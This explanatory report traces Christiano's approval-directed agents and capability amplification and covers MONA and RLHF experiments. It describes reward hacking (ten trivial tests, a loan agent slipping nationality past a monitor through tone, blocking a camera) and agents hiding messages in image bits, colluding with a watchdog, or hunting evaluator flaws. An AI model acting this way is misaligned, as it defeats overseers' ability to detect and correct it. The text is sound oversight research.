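# Capability amplification: why human approval was judged insufficient, and how copies of a weak policy might form a stronger one

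## Approval-directed agents: the proposal that came first

Capability amplification is an idea from AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that do what their users want. It is meant for cases where nobody can specify a system's good behaviour, or even judge it directly, and instead gives a procedure for turning a given way of behaving into a better one. Paul Christiano published the idea in October 2016. *Supervising AI Growth* (Davey, 2016), an article for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funded the work, describes him as a doctoral student in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. The idea grew out of his December 2014 design, the approval-directed agent, and its purpose is hard to understand without that design.

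### Hugh and Arthur

A *policy* is a mapping from what a system observes to what it does. A chess program's policy assigns a move to each position, including positions that no game will ever reach. Most questions about how a powerful AI should behave are questions about which policy it should have.

In 2014 the usual assumption was that such a system would be *goal-directed*, meaning it would have a description of a desirable outcome and take whichever action it expected to bring that outcome about. People concerned with AI safety worried mostly about the description. If artificial agents are as capable as people and pursue their own objectives, those objectives may shape the future as much as human ones do, so the research problem seemed to be finding goals that humans would find acceptable.

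Christiano suggested doing without the goal. He imagined a human, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called this behaviour *approval-directed* and called Hugh the *overseer*, meaning the person, or later the system, that rates an agent's proposed actions.

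In chess, a goal-directed Arthur looks for the move most likely to win, while an approval-directed Arthur looks for the move that Hugh would think best after long study. If Hugh would get the position wrong, Arthur plays the wrong move, so its decisions can be no better than Hugh's considered judgement. Hugh does not have to study the position, because Arthur acts on a prediction of what Hugh would say. Christiano thought that a few hours at a desk under ordinary conditions was about the right amount of study for Arthur to assume.

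Christiano thought the most credible proposals for a powerful agent's goals relied on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom had called "indirect normativity", which means describing what is good by describing how to find out. But he objected that judging outcomes demands too much of an overseer. To rate a whole future, which may last billions of years, a person would need to know more than humanity yet knows and to have decided what kind of society is worth wanting. Rating an action takes much less. Suppose Arthur must pick one of two boxes, and one of them holds a diamond. Hugh does not have to find out where the diamond is. He only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given the evidence Arthur has and the time Arthur has to think. Christiano's general claim was that an overseer has to know everything the AI system knows and nothing more. That is still hard when the system knows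 a great deal, but it is easier than evaluating the whole future.

Hugh's ratings need to reflect how bad each mistake would be. In Christiano's example, Arthur can drive across a bridge or stop. He thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur drives. This scale treats needless caution as being just as bad as falling into a river. If Hugh would instead rate stopping 0.995 even when the bridge is sound, stopping has an expected rating slightly above 0.995, compared with 0.99 for driving, so Arthur stops.

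Christiano considered several ways for Arthur to learn how Hugh would rate each action. One was to ask a system that could answer questions in plain English. The version closest to ordinary machine learning uses examples. At each step Arthur predicts a rating for every available action and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. From time to time Hugh enters a real rating, for that step or an earlier one, and Arthur corrects its model. An agent built to collect high ratings would have a reason to tamper with the person entering them, but on Christiano's account Arthur does not, because it only predicts what Hugh will enter and acts on the prediction.

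One objection is that an approval-directed agent might still have goals internally. To predict Hugh well, Arthur has to choose which calculations to run, and it might choose them to serve the goal of predicting well. Christiano answered that these choices could be approval-directed too, with Arthur running a calculation because Hugh would rate running it highly. At some level this explanation has to stop, and the program moves data from one register to another because that is the next instruction. But the same is true of goal-directed programs, so it doesn't show that approval-directed ones are impossible.

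### What the design was supposed to gain

Much of Christiano's case for approval-directed agents concerned mistakes by their builders. The builders of a goal-directed system must choose its goal, its decision theory (the rule by which it turns beliefs and goals into choices), its prior beliefs and even its attitude towards infinite quantities before it runs. If the goal is wrong, the system may never correct it. An approval-directed agent fixes much less in advance. In a situation that nobody foresaw, it does what Hugh would approve of, and Hugh need not decide what that is until the situation arises. If Hugh would approve of a change in how Arthur reasons, or in who oversees it, Arthur makes the change. Christiano later applied the same reasoning to an agent that has been firmly instructed to switch off but calculates that it could serve its users better by staying on. An approval-directed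 agent switches off if the user rates that action more highly.

He also expected the design to fail gracefully. If Hugh is so apathetic that he rates everything after a glance, Arthur will be lazy and half-hearted, and Hugh will presumably notice. By contrast, a system with a slightly wrong goal can work against its users and have a motive to hide it. If Arthur turns out far more intelligent than Hugh expected, some of that intelligence will be wasted, but this can be fixed by trial and error. Christiano made an exception for the case in which Hugh approves of actions that hide the mistake.

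The remaining advantage, which led to the later work, was that overseer and agent could start out simple and grow together. Hugh's rating of an action is whatever he would say if asked, and he can consult Arthur before answering. Hugh also oversees this second Arthur, and can consult a third when rating the second, and so on. The definition covers the whole regress before Arthur has taken any action. Arthur's help is worth little at first, because Arthur has seen few ratings. As the ratings accumulate, Arthur improves, Hugh judges better with Arthur than alone, and Arthur learns from those better judgments. Christiano called this bootstrapping. It requires that the simple overseers approve of handing over to more capable ones, and that they can tell an improvement from a change for the worse.

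Oversight of this kind is slow, and Christiano was willing to have a human spend days on a decision that an AI made in seconds. Slow oversight is still practical because of *distillation*, which means training a fast model to reproduce what a slow system does. Here the slow system is a human together with many AI assistants, and the resulting model can serve as the assistant in the next round.

Christiano argued for these three advantages in 2014 but reported no experiments to support any of them. The claim about graceful failure, in particular, depends on the kind of mistake being considered.

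### A protocol with a challenger

The 2014 proposal left open how a busy human could oversee a system that makes thousands of decisions. Christiano gave a definite procedure in *Concrete approval-directed agents*. He took for granted a powerful algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial from the scores it receives, and he used two separate learners, A and B. Whenever the system has to act, it goes through these steps:

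1. The system asks A for an action, in the form of a string of bits. With probability 99% it carries out the action and moves on to the next decision.
2. In the remaining 1% of cases it first asks B for a single bit. If the bit is 0, B has let the proposal pass; the system carries out the action and B gets a payoff of 0.
3. If the bit is 1, B has challenged the proposal. The system notifies a human operator and asks her to score both the action and the challenge.
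4. The operator may start up any number of further approval-directed agents to help her. They follow these same steps without the shortcut in step 1, so that B has an opportunity to challenge every action they propose.
5. The operator gives A a payoff of +1 or −1, depending on whether the action seems a good one, and gives B +1 or −1, depending on whether the challenge was appropriate.
6. The system returns to step 1 without having acted, and asks A for a new action.

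The human sees at most one decision in a hundred, and fewer if B is often satisfied. If B thinks the human will agree with a challenge with probability *p*, then challenging has an expected payoff of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. Staying silent pays 0, so B should challenge whenever it thinks the human is more likely than not to agree. A proposes its action before it is decided whether there will be a review, and it learns only from the rounds that end in a score, so its best course is always to propose the action that would do best under review.

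Christiano called it critical that, in step 4, the operator use the additional agents to find and weigh faults in A's proposal, since she may be unable to find them by herself. She can also consult such agents before the protocol starts, for instance to look for software faults that A might use to undermine the evaluation. The protocol therefore turns the bootstrapping of 2014 into a procedure that could be programmed. Christiano thought a programmer could write the code immediately, apart from the two learners, which were a difficult instance of a familiar problem. He did not expect the result to perform well in most domains.

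A and B learn about the situation from a description that the system supplies to both. A's job includes keeping that description up to date. A can write down a piece of information or forget part of the history, and the operator judges these actions like any other.

Christiano set a demanding standard for approval-directed agents. If some kind of AI system could do a task with a given amount of resources, an approval-directed agent should be able to do it with not many more, and in a way that fits the operator's preferences. For example, suppose learning algorithms can produce a system that would design a working rocket if rockets were the best way to get more paperclips. The same algorithms should be able to produce an approval-directed agent that designs a rocket for an operator who wants one, without side effects she would object to.

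Christiano thought this depended on a few hopes, which he named. *Explicability* is the hope that AI systems can explain why an action is right nearly as well as they can choose it, even if the explanation takes longer. *Efficacy* is the hope that an operator with AI assistants can evaluate those explanations as if she were as smart as the assistants. *Soundness* is the hope that the learners cannot find bad actions that withstand criticism. He had already had to give up one safeguard meant to ensure soundness. In an earlier version, a third and slightly less intelligent learner, a "watchdog", filtered whatever A and B sent to the operator. He removed it when he saw that A and B might implicitly communicate with the watchdog, in which case its lesser intelligence guaranteed nothing. He said this might be a bad omen.

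By October 2016, Christiano was describing the selection of decisions for review a little differently. In Davey's account, reviewers look at the decisions where feedback would most reduce the system's uncertainty. Christiano gave the example of a phone that interrupts a call to announce a calendar event. The phone has never done anything comparable and cannot determine whether the interruption was right, so it sends a record of the decision to a human evaluator, who asks the owner how he felt about it. For phones that understand the consequences better than their owners do, Christiano proposed that a less capable System 1 do the laborious part of evaluating a more capable System 2, which would then help train System 3, with humans supplying a shrinking share of the input.

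### The posts in order

Christiano published most of this work on a blog, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, and other sites later republished several of the posts, so the original dates are easy to lose. The approval-directed proposal appeared on 1 December 2014. The protocol with A and B came later, probably before October 2016, because Christiano still describes it with the word "bootstrapping", which he later dropped as too broad. *Capability amplification* introduced the replacement term on 2 October 2016. Meta-execution, his concrete scheme for building a stronger agent from copies of a weaker one, came after that post, to which he added a note naming it as his best proposal so far. In *My recent posts*, a round-up of one month's writing, he lists it alongside two companion ideas, reliability amplification (combining copies so that the whole fails less often) and security amplification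 (combining them so that inputs that cause misbehaviour are harder to find). Christiano assembled these pieces in ALBA, an algorithm of 2016 that he was also implementing as a program.

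## Why approval alone was judged insufficient for superhuman tasks

Hugh's judgement limits what Arthur can do. This hardly matters for a phone deciding whether to interrupt a call, because a person can judge that well enough. It matters much more for tasks that no person does well, such as planning decades ahead, which are the tasks people would most want a powerful AI to do. Christiano came to think that approval alone could not enable an agent to do them. His reasons concern what an overseer has to know and what happens when the agent knows something the overseer does not.

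### The lesser of two abilities

In *Approval directed agents* (2014), Christiano described an agent, Arthur, whose decisions are limited by the weaker of two abilities, its own and those of the human, Hugh, because it takes an action only if the action looks good to both. If Hugh plays chess like a beginner, he holds back an Arthur who could play like a grandmaster. If Hugh is the grandmaster and Arthur the beginner, Arthur plays badly because it cannot predict which moves Hugh would prefer.

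Christiano later described abilities as only partly ordered, so that each of two agents may be better than the other in some respect, whereas the term "minimum" suggests a single scale. On this view, a trained agent can do roughly those tasks that its overseer can perform and the learning algorithm can also learn, and this set may be smaller than either of the two alone. If each trained agent became the overseer of the next, and nothing raised its ability in between, the agents would get weaker with each round. The 2014 bootstrapping scheme therefore depends entirely on how much better Hugh judges with Arthur's help than without it.

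The chess example makes the ceiling look lower than it is. The ceiling depends on what the overseer can recognise as good, which is often more than she could do herself, and Hugh may recognise a strong move that he would never have found. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method in which the agent's foresight comes from the overseer's approval. It rejects as too conservative a scheme in which the overseer may approve a plan's first step only if she could complete the whole plan, because evaluating a plan is in practice easier than producing one and carrying it out.

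Chess is also unusual in that every game ends in a result, so an agent can learn from its wins and losses without anyone rating its moves. Christiano granted in *Concrete approval-directed agents* that wherever such direct feedback exists, an operator can evaluate an AI system by letting it do the task and scoring the outcome. The ceiling matters where no such score is available. For example, a decision about basic science may affect cancer treatment forty years later, and no learning algorithm can practise on enough forty-year trials to discover the connection. The overseer has to predict the long-term effects and include that prediction in her rating, so the agent's foresight is only as good as hers. Christiano concluded that training on a human's ratings would produce only human-level reasoning about distant consequences, or about what is good.

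### When ratings are good enough

A formula makes the agent's rule precise. The agent chooses the action *a* that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ 𝔼⁰[f(a) | E⁰] ℙ¹(E⁰ | E¹)

The superscript 0 marks the overseer and the superscript 1 marks the agent. The symbols have these meanings:

- f(a) is how good the action really is, by the standards of the person the agent works for.
- E¹ is the evidence the agent has when it chooses.
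- E⁰ is the evidence the overseer has when rating the action.
- 𝔼⁰[f(a) | E⁰] is how good the overseer expects the action to be, given that evidence. This is the rating.
- ℙ¹(E⁰ | E¹) is the probability the agent assigns, given its own evidence, to the overseer's having the evidence E⁰.

The sum covers every body of evidence the overseer might have and weights each possible rating by how likely the agent thinks it is, so the total is the rating the agent expects. This formula expresses Arthur's rule from 2014.

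The user would like the agent to maximise something else, namely 𝔼¹[f(a) | E¹], the agent's own best estimate of how good the action is. The two quantities are equal if the overseer has all of the agent's evidence, possibly with more besides, and if both would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. In that case the superscripts on 𝔼 and ℙ can go, and a standard result in probability, the law of total expectation, gives:

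Σ 𝔼[f(a) | E⁰] ℙ(E⁰ | E¹) = 𝔼[f(a) | E¹]

The condition is that your current estimate equals the average of a better-informed person's estimates, taken over everything she might turn out to know. "Evidence" has to include the results of calculations and arguments, because people with the same data can differ in what they have worked out from it. When the condition holds, the agent loses nothing by deferring to the overseer. Even if it is unsure what she would say, the action with the highest expected rating is also the best action as far as the agent can tell.

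The bridge example from 2014, in which Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold and Arthur does not, fits this formula and shows what the ratings have to contain. Christiano gave only the 1% chance of a collapse, so the payoffs here are illustrative. Crossing safely is worth +1, falling into the river −1000, and taking a detour 0. If Hugh's ratings match these values, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1000) = −9.01, so Arthur takes the detour. It would drive across only if the chance of collapse were below 1 in 1,001.

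Arthur drove when Hugh rated the better action 1 and the other action 0. Hugh knew just as much about the bridge in that case, but a rating of 1 or 0 does not estimate f(a), because it shows only which action was better, not by how much.

Christiano proposed two remedies. One was to let the ratings reflect the stakes. The other was for Hugh to judge the decision by what Arthur knew at the time, so that driving earns a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. Christiano thought Hugh should probably do both, and noted that this is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and what possibilities it is considering. Even in this simple case, an overseer benefits from seeing the agent's reasoning as well as its action.

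### When the agent knows more

Suppose the roles are reversed. Arthur has looked under the bridge, found a crack and worked out that the bridge will collapse. Hugh has not looked and puts the chance of a collapse at 1 in 10,000. With the same payoffs, he rates driving at 0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × (−1000), or about 0.90, and the detour at 0. Arthur correctly predicts these ratings and drives onto a bridge that it knows will fall, even though Hugh has accounted for the stakes and made no error in reasoning. Arthur also has no incentive to mention the crack unless Hugh rewards the disclosure itself, because staying silent earns 0.90 and the best rating available once Hugh knows about the crack is 0.

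The 2014 definition excluded this case by having Arthur estimate what Hugh would say if he understood the current situation and had a few hours to decide. When real people give the ratings, somebody has to make sure they understand the situation. Christiano discussed this difference in *Abstract approval-direction*. Learning from examples requires ratings that somebody has given, so it limits the overseer's reflection to something people can carry out, such as a week of work with existing AI systems. He called it a big open question whether that would inform a person well enough to evaluate an AI system's decisions.

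Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that even an overseer more intelligent than the agent can face this problem, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. Their research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, points out that the approval-directed approach assumes that a smarter agent, given time, can adequately oversee a simpler one. Their counterexample is a system that learns to write novels from a collection of human novels. It may be much less intelligent than its human judge and still copy an existing novel, using a simple rewriting scheme to hide the copying from a text search. The judge would easily see the copying if she had both books side by side, but she does not know which book to look for.

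In another of their examples, system A generates pictures of cats, and system B has to make sure that A isn't sending secret messages to a third system, C, in the lowest-order bits of the images, which would otherwise be random. A and B both know C's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to C, but only C has the private key needed to read it. B can't tell an encrypted message from random noise, so it has to give the same rating to pictures with and without messages, no matter how much more intelligent it is than A.

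This is the *informed oversight* problem, and the article *Informed oversight* gives a general condition for avoiding it. The overseer's rating must be an "efficient estimate" of the action's true value relative to the agent. Roughly, this means that an agent that knows the rating cannot tell whether it is too high or too low. Arthur knew that Hugh's rating of the bridge crossing was too high, so that rating was not efficient. The problem arises because an agent may have thoughts while choosing an action that the overseer never has.

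Christiano later tried to define what it would mean for an overseer to be better informed in the required sense. In *Towards formalizing universality* he rejected the obvious definition, that the better-informed party is more accurate about everything. Nobody could satisfy it, because learning a true fact almost always moves some of a person's other beliefs in the wrong direction. His definition instead asks whom a third person would trust. Written with the superscripts used above, the overseer's beliefs *dominate* the agent's if, for every bounded quantity X:

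𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼⁰, 𝔼¹)] = 𝔼[𝔼⁰[X] | Φ(𝔼⁰, 𝔼¹)]

Here 𝔼 stands for the expectations of the person making the comparison, and Φ is any suitably simple fact about what the overseer and the agent believe. If she learns that the overseer expects X to be about 3 and the agent expects it to be about 7, her own best guess should be about 3, whatever else she learns about the two sets of beliefs. If the overseer dominates the agent in this sense, an argument for approval is valid. The agent prefers one action to another because the overseer expects it to be better, and anyone who trusts the overseer in this way must expect the same.

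No fixed overseer can dominate every agent under this definition, because some possible computation will always have more sophisticated beliefs than the overseer. Christiano therefore looked for a family of overseers, each matched to the system it judges and only slightly more powerful than it. The definition also depends on whose trust is being considered. Engineers might believe that an overseer is better informed than their AI system, while the system's users, who have different beliefs, disagree.

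### Searching for high ratings

In the examples so far, the agent happens to know something that the overseer does not. The problem gets worse when the agent searches through many actions for the one with the highest rating, because the search tends to find actions that the overseer mistakenly rates too highly.

A small calculation, with figures invented for this report, shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that one possible action in 100 is good, and the overseer rates it 9. One in a million is harmful but looks better than the good ones, so the overseer rates it 10. She rates all the others 5. The agent examines some number of actions at random and takes the one with the highest rating.

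| Actions examined | Chance of finding a good action | Chance of taking a harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | nearly 100% | over 99.99% |

The overseer is equally reliable in every row, with one wrong rating in a million. A modest search makes the agent useful, but a much larger one almost certainly leads to harm. This result assumes that some harmful action gets a higher rating than any good one, and a smaller error by the overseer might not lead to harm. However, an agent that could model the overseer's weaknesses would not need to examine ten million actions at random.

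An agent that searches for high ratings is likely to find a harmful plan that looks excellent to the overseer. She would be less likely to make this mistake if she took the decisions herself, because a person who works out a sophisticated plan generally understands why it should work. She could still arrive at a harmful plan that looks excellent, but it would take bad luck or a powerful search of her own, which would carry the same danger.

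Some proposals may also get high ratings by affecting the person who reads them. An approval-directed system has limited incentive to do this, since the incentive exists only when a human looks at the proposed action. Christiano nevertheless accepted that a proposal could become so well adapted to winning approval that merely viewing it would distort the overseer's judgement. He reported that some safety researchers considered this a fatal objection. He distinguished attacks that a system can recover from, such as a lie that another AI system can rebut, from those it cannot, such as a threat to the user or an attack on her computer that registers her approval before she has consulted anyone.

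Training the agent to imitate a person avoids the search, because an imitator tries to do what the person would have done and has no reason to look for actions that she would overrate. Christiano considered this option, but imitation limits the agent more strictly than approval does, because the agent can no longer benefit from the overseer's ability to recognise a plan that she could not have produced. He also noted that researchers had hardly explored imitation in domains where AI systems can outperform people or can do the task only in a very inhuman way.

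### Explanations and assistants

Christiano hoped to close the gap between overseer and agent by having AI systems explain their actions and by giving the overseer AI assistants. His protocol with a challenger depends on three hopes (explicability, efficacy and soundness), each of which is more demanding than it first appears.

*Explicability* requires AI systems to be able to learn to behave well when the only feedback they receive is on the quality of their explanations, which is more demanding than being able to explain their choices. Christiano illustrates the difficulty with a drone. It is much easier to train a system to fly one by rewarding good flights than to build a system that can explain why a particular motor command suits a particular moment. Explanations matter most where a demonstration would not be enough to judge a choice, for instance because the overseer could not tell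 whether the system had succeeded or because the task would take too long.

In some cases of informed oversight, the agent can solve the problem by explaining its answer. Suppose an agent has to fill in part of a Sudoku grid in a way that fits some complete solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but if it has many solutions, hers will probably not match the agent's partial one, so she cannot tell whether the agent's answer can be completed. The agent can fix this by showing her its complete solution, which she can then check.

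An agent that hid a message in a cat picture could prove the picture was bad by revealing the message, but an honest agent has no short proof that its picture contains no hidden message. A comment on *Informed oversight* drew this distinction and added that realistic cases will usually have many arguments on both sides. In those cases, the overseer needs a way to get the agent to produce the arguments against its own proposal.

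Taylor and colleagues describe Christiano's suggestion of training an agent to produce a report alongside each action. For the novelist, the report could list the books that the story copies or refers to. The agent would have to make the report as informative as possible even when that lowers the story's rating. Such a reward is hard to design because, if one agent chooses both the action and the report, and informative reports increase its reward, it will tend to choose actions that give it a lot to report. Taylor and colleagues also pointed out that nobody knows what form the reports should take. A list of sources exposes plagiarism but would not expose a hidden message or some other offence that the designers had not thought of.

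*Efficacy* requires the operator to judge explanations as if she were as smart as her AI assistants. She could always do this trivially by letting them decide, but Christiano needed her and her assistants to learn to evaluate explanations without any outside source of correct answers, so that all direction ultimately comes from her own choices.

Christiano argued that the assistants would be good enough. Before the operator meets a new system, she and other users will have worked with many slightly less powerful ones, and she can consult others of about equal power while she evaluates it. But if the assistants are slightly weaker than the agent, the agent may still find something they miss. If they are equally strong, the operator has to know that she can trust them, which is the original problem. The same difficulty arises in *MONA*, which considers letting a powerful AI system predict how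 well a plan will turn out. The predictor may understand the plan, but the overseer then has to worry about whether the predictor is serving her interests. Christiano noted that, as far as he knew, nobody had studied this kind of bootstrapping.

*Soundness* requires an evaluation that AI systems cannot learn to undermine. The operator can improve the evaluation by running it, seeing which attacks succeed and fixing the weaknesses they reveal. Christiano recognised that this works only for attacks that the operator can tolerate a few times, and that some failures would be unacceptable even once.

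### Approving of the reasoning

All of this assumes that the overseer, Hugh, judges finished actions. Christiano also considered having him approve of the individual steps in the agent's reasoning. If Hugh rates some actions highly because he misunderstands them, an agent that maximises his ratings will look for those actions. But Hugh would disapprove of reasoning meant to find his mistakes, so an agent that reasoned only in ways he approved of would never begin the search. Christiano gave the example of a system that looks for an unknown security flaw in the evaluator's software so that it can award itself a perfect score, which an overseer would stop if he could see the search under way.

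In *Abstract approval-direction* he described two ways to organise such an agent. Every internal decision could aim at raising the final action's rating, or each could have its own rating. He preferred the second, but it does not fit easily with ordinary machine learning, which starts from the desired output and adjusts whatever internal processes led to it. The rating of each internal step is then only a crude reflection of the final action's rating, so the system may end up optimising the final rating.

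In 2014 Christiano thought that approval-directed agents probably could not come from a black-box search, which judges candidate agents only by their behaviour. In a note added later to the essay, he wrote that such a search, or ordinary training by gradient descent, could probably produce them. His main priority was now to handle that case or to understand exactly what stood in the way. This made the proposal relevant to the systems people were likely to build, but it also meant he could not assume that their internal steps would be open to inspection.

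Transparency, the effort to make a system's internal workings understandable, would let the overseer see the agent's thoughts. She could then use everything the agent knows, and her ratings would become efficient. But *Informed oversight* notes that she would have to understand how the agent's mind is organised, whereas a general solution would assume little about that. Taylor and colleagues surveyed the methods available at the time, including one by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin that approximates a system's behaviour around a single case with a simple formula, so that a person can see which features mattered most. Taylor's group considered such work a good first step, but found that none of it addressed a highly capable system that might manipulate its supervisors.

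*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still uses the idea. It describes an overseer who asks an AI system about the side effects of its plan. The system either answers honestly or decides to deceive her, and she could detect that decision if she had access to its reasoning. The paper calls this approach tractable in principle but leaves open whether it will work in practice. It also notes that the approach would miss harms the system itself does not foresee. If a system designed a new compound without foreseeing its destructive properties, its reasoning would contain no sign of the danger.

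Training can create a similar blind spot. An agent may think about some harmless-looking subject in a way that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement. Training rewards the resulting high ratings and so strengthens the habit. The agent never intended to deceive anyone, so an overseer who looked only for bad intentions would miss the problem. Christiano's later work on universality allows for this in principle, because an overseer can be better informed than the whole process that selected the agent, as well as the agent itself, but this requires her to understand even more.

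### What an overseer would have to be

Each of these replies narrows the gap between overseer and agent in some cases, but only if the overseer can use what she receives. She must be able to follow explanations and hear the arguments against them, tell which assistants to trust, and understand what she sees of the agent's workings. These limits are not an objection to approval where the overseer already knows what the agent knows. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a later post for readers who doubt amplification, discusses approval-direction on its own. It compares approval-direction with the observation-utility agent, which Abram Demski described in a 2018 post. Such an agent evaluates every plan with its current goals, so it has no reason to change them to something easier to satisfy.

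Approval remained a training signal, but there was no overseer stronger than the agent. Christiano thought the most promising way to get one was to treat good reasoning as a series of short steps, each simple enough for a human to oversee, and then let the reasoning run for longer.

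## What experiments show about training on approval

Experiments, mostly on language models, have tested parts of both Christiano's 2014 case for approval-directed agents and his later argument that approval alone is not enough.

### Approval with no credit for later reward

The closest test of the 2014 proposal is *MONA*, which Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma, David Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in January 2025. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the paper cites approval-directed agents as a similar idea. It addresses *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. Some hacks take a single action, but MONA is meant to prevent multi-step hacks, in which no single action would be enough.

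In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for everything that follows it. In situation *s*, the agent learns to choose the action *a* that maximises

r(s, a) + 𝔼[all later rewards]

and so it may learn to spend one step arranging an easy reward for the next. A MONA agent maximises a different sum:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can look as far ahead as she likes, and even commission a research project before rating the action, but her rating must not depend on what the action led to. The agent can still gain by making a bad action look good to her, but not by setting up a trick for a later step.

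The DeepMind team compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same supervision for both.

In Test-driven Development, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) turns a programming problem into ten test cases and then writes code to pass them. A second model rates the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The code earns a reward for the share of the tests it passes. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting lists, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, already in order, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent earned more of the training reward, while the MONA agent did better on a separate set of high-quality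 tests. *MONA* shows the size of both differences only in graphs. The model already solved such problems too well to improve, so the team had told it that it was a "bad programmer", which they believe affected its learning in subtle ways.

The second environment, Loan Application, tests whether an agent will hide information from a monitor. The agent has to summarise an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalises any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their finances only 70% of the time. A correct decision earns +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, while one that uses it can reach 1.

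The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For one Welsh teacher who earned barely more than she spent, the agent wrote that she had "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that she had "very little disposable income". Swapping nationalities greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but left the MONA agent's score unchanged, at roughly 0.4. The MONA agent therefore earned up to 0.6 less reward per decision only because it did not use information the designers had forbidden, but a developer who saw only the scores would have concluded that MONA was the worse method.

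The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent is meant to earn only one point. But it can block the camera's view with one box and then push both in for two points. The designers' own scoring, which the agent never sees, subtracts a point for the second box, so the hack scores zero. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses data DeepMind released to report reward hacking rates of 91.5% under ordinary training and 0.0% under MONA. These figures confirm the published contrast but are not an independent replication. In another DeepMind test, an agent that already hacked every time stopped doing so under MONA, so the method does more than keep a new agent from discovering the hack.

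### Why the method is safer and why it has a ceiling

These results support the 2014 claim that an agent guided by predicted approval has no reason to tamper with the process that scores it. The overseer did not have to detect the hack in any of the environments, because blocking the camera or slanting a summary earned no extra reward at the time, and MONA did not credit these actions with the reward they made possible later.

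The protection depends on basing approval on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, without waiting to see how it turns out. In another version of the loan task, the DeepMind team computed the approval by giving the agent's summary to a frozen model, which no longer learns, and scoring that model's decision. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model would detect the applicant's nationality, and the reward hacking returned.

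The overseer's judgement also matters more than the two formulas suggest. On the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Lindner why the MONA agent did not write trivial tests anyway, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner replied that the model rating the tests probably scored more comprehensive ones slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not tried a rater that scored correctness alone. Lindner thought the higher scores for comprehensive tests made the experiment more realistic, because a person would also find ten identical tests odd. MONA thus needs an overseer who rates honest work at least slightly above the first step of a hack, even if she does not recognise the hack.

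A capable agent might find a first step that the overseer likes better. Filan raised with Lindner an objection that Richard Ngo had made in 2020. Suppose an AI system is writing a book, and the overseer rates its first paragraph by imagining how the book will continue. If she imagines a book that would sell well but doesn't notice that it would be propaganda, her approval rewards the first step towards propaganda. The agent has then exploited a long-term plan that only she imagined. Lindner accepted that a superhuman system could make a bad strategy look good, but expected the bad strategies it was likely to discover by default to look worse to people than a plan they understood.

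The restriction that makes MONA safer also limits what the agent can achieve. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. *MONA* acknowledges that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with its method, because an overseer who did not foresee the move's value would not have approved of it.

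Suppose the approval for an action is the reward that an expert would go on to collect if she took over after it. The agent then picks the best action on the assumption that the expert will choose every later one. The policy improvement theorem guarantees that an agent that does this at every step earns at least as much as the expert. This explains how an approval-trained agent can exceed its overseer, while imitation can only match her. But because each choice assumes that the expert takes over afterwards, the agent is guaranteed to do as well as the best possible policy only if the approval already reflects how that policy would continue. To give such ratings, an overseer would have to know how much reward perfect play would earn.

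In Camera Dropbox, the researchers could supply nearly perfect approval because they could compute the ideal policy. Heath tried replacing this approval with approval that a model had learned from data. In small pilot runs with the best learned overseer, the agent never hacked its reward, but it did what its designers wanted only 11.9% of the time, far less often than with nearly perfect approval.

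The DeepMind team advised developers of early 2025 systems to try monitoring for reward hacking before resorting to MONA. They saw MONA as preparation for much more capable systems, whose reward hacking people might be unable to detect.

### Wrong answers that persuade people

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step, such as a wrong but convincing answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this problem with human evaluators. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains one model to predict people's ratings, then trains a language model to earn high predicted ratings. It had become the most popular way to refine a language model after its initial training.

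In the experiment's first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. The researchers knew the correct results, so they could compare what people approved of with what was right. They recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. For 250 questions, each group judged outputs from the models before and after RLHF, without knowing which model had produced them.

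For the reading task, the researchers tried two training rewards, one from a model of human judgements on the same kind of question and one from a model of general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because their evaluators mostly relied on simple tests.

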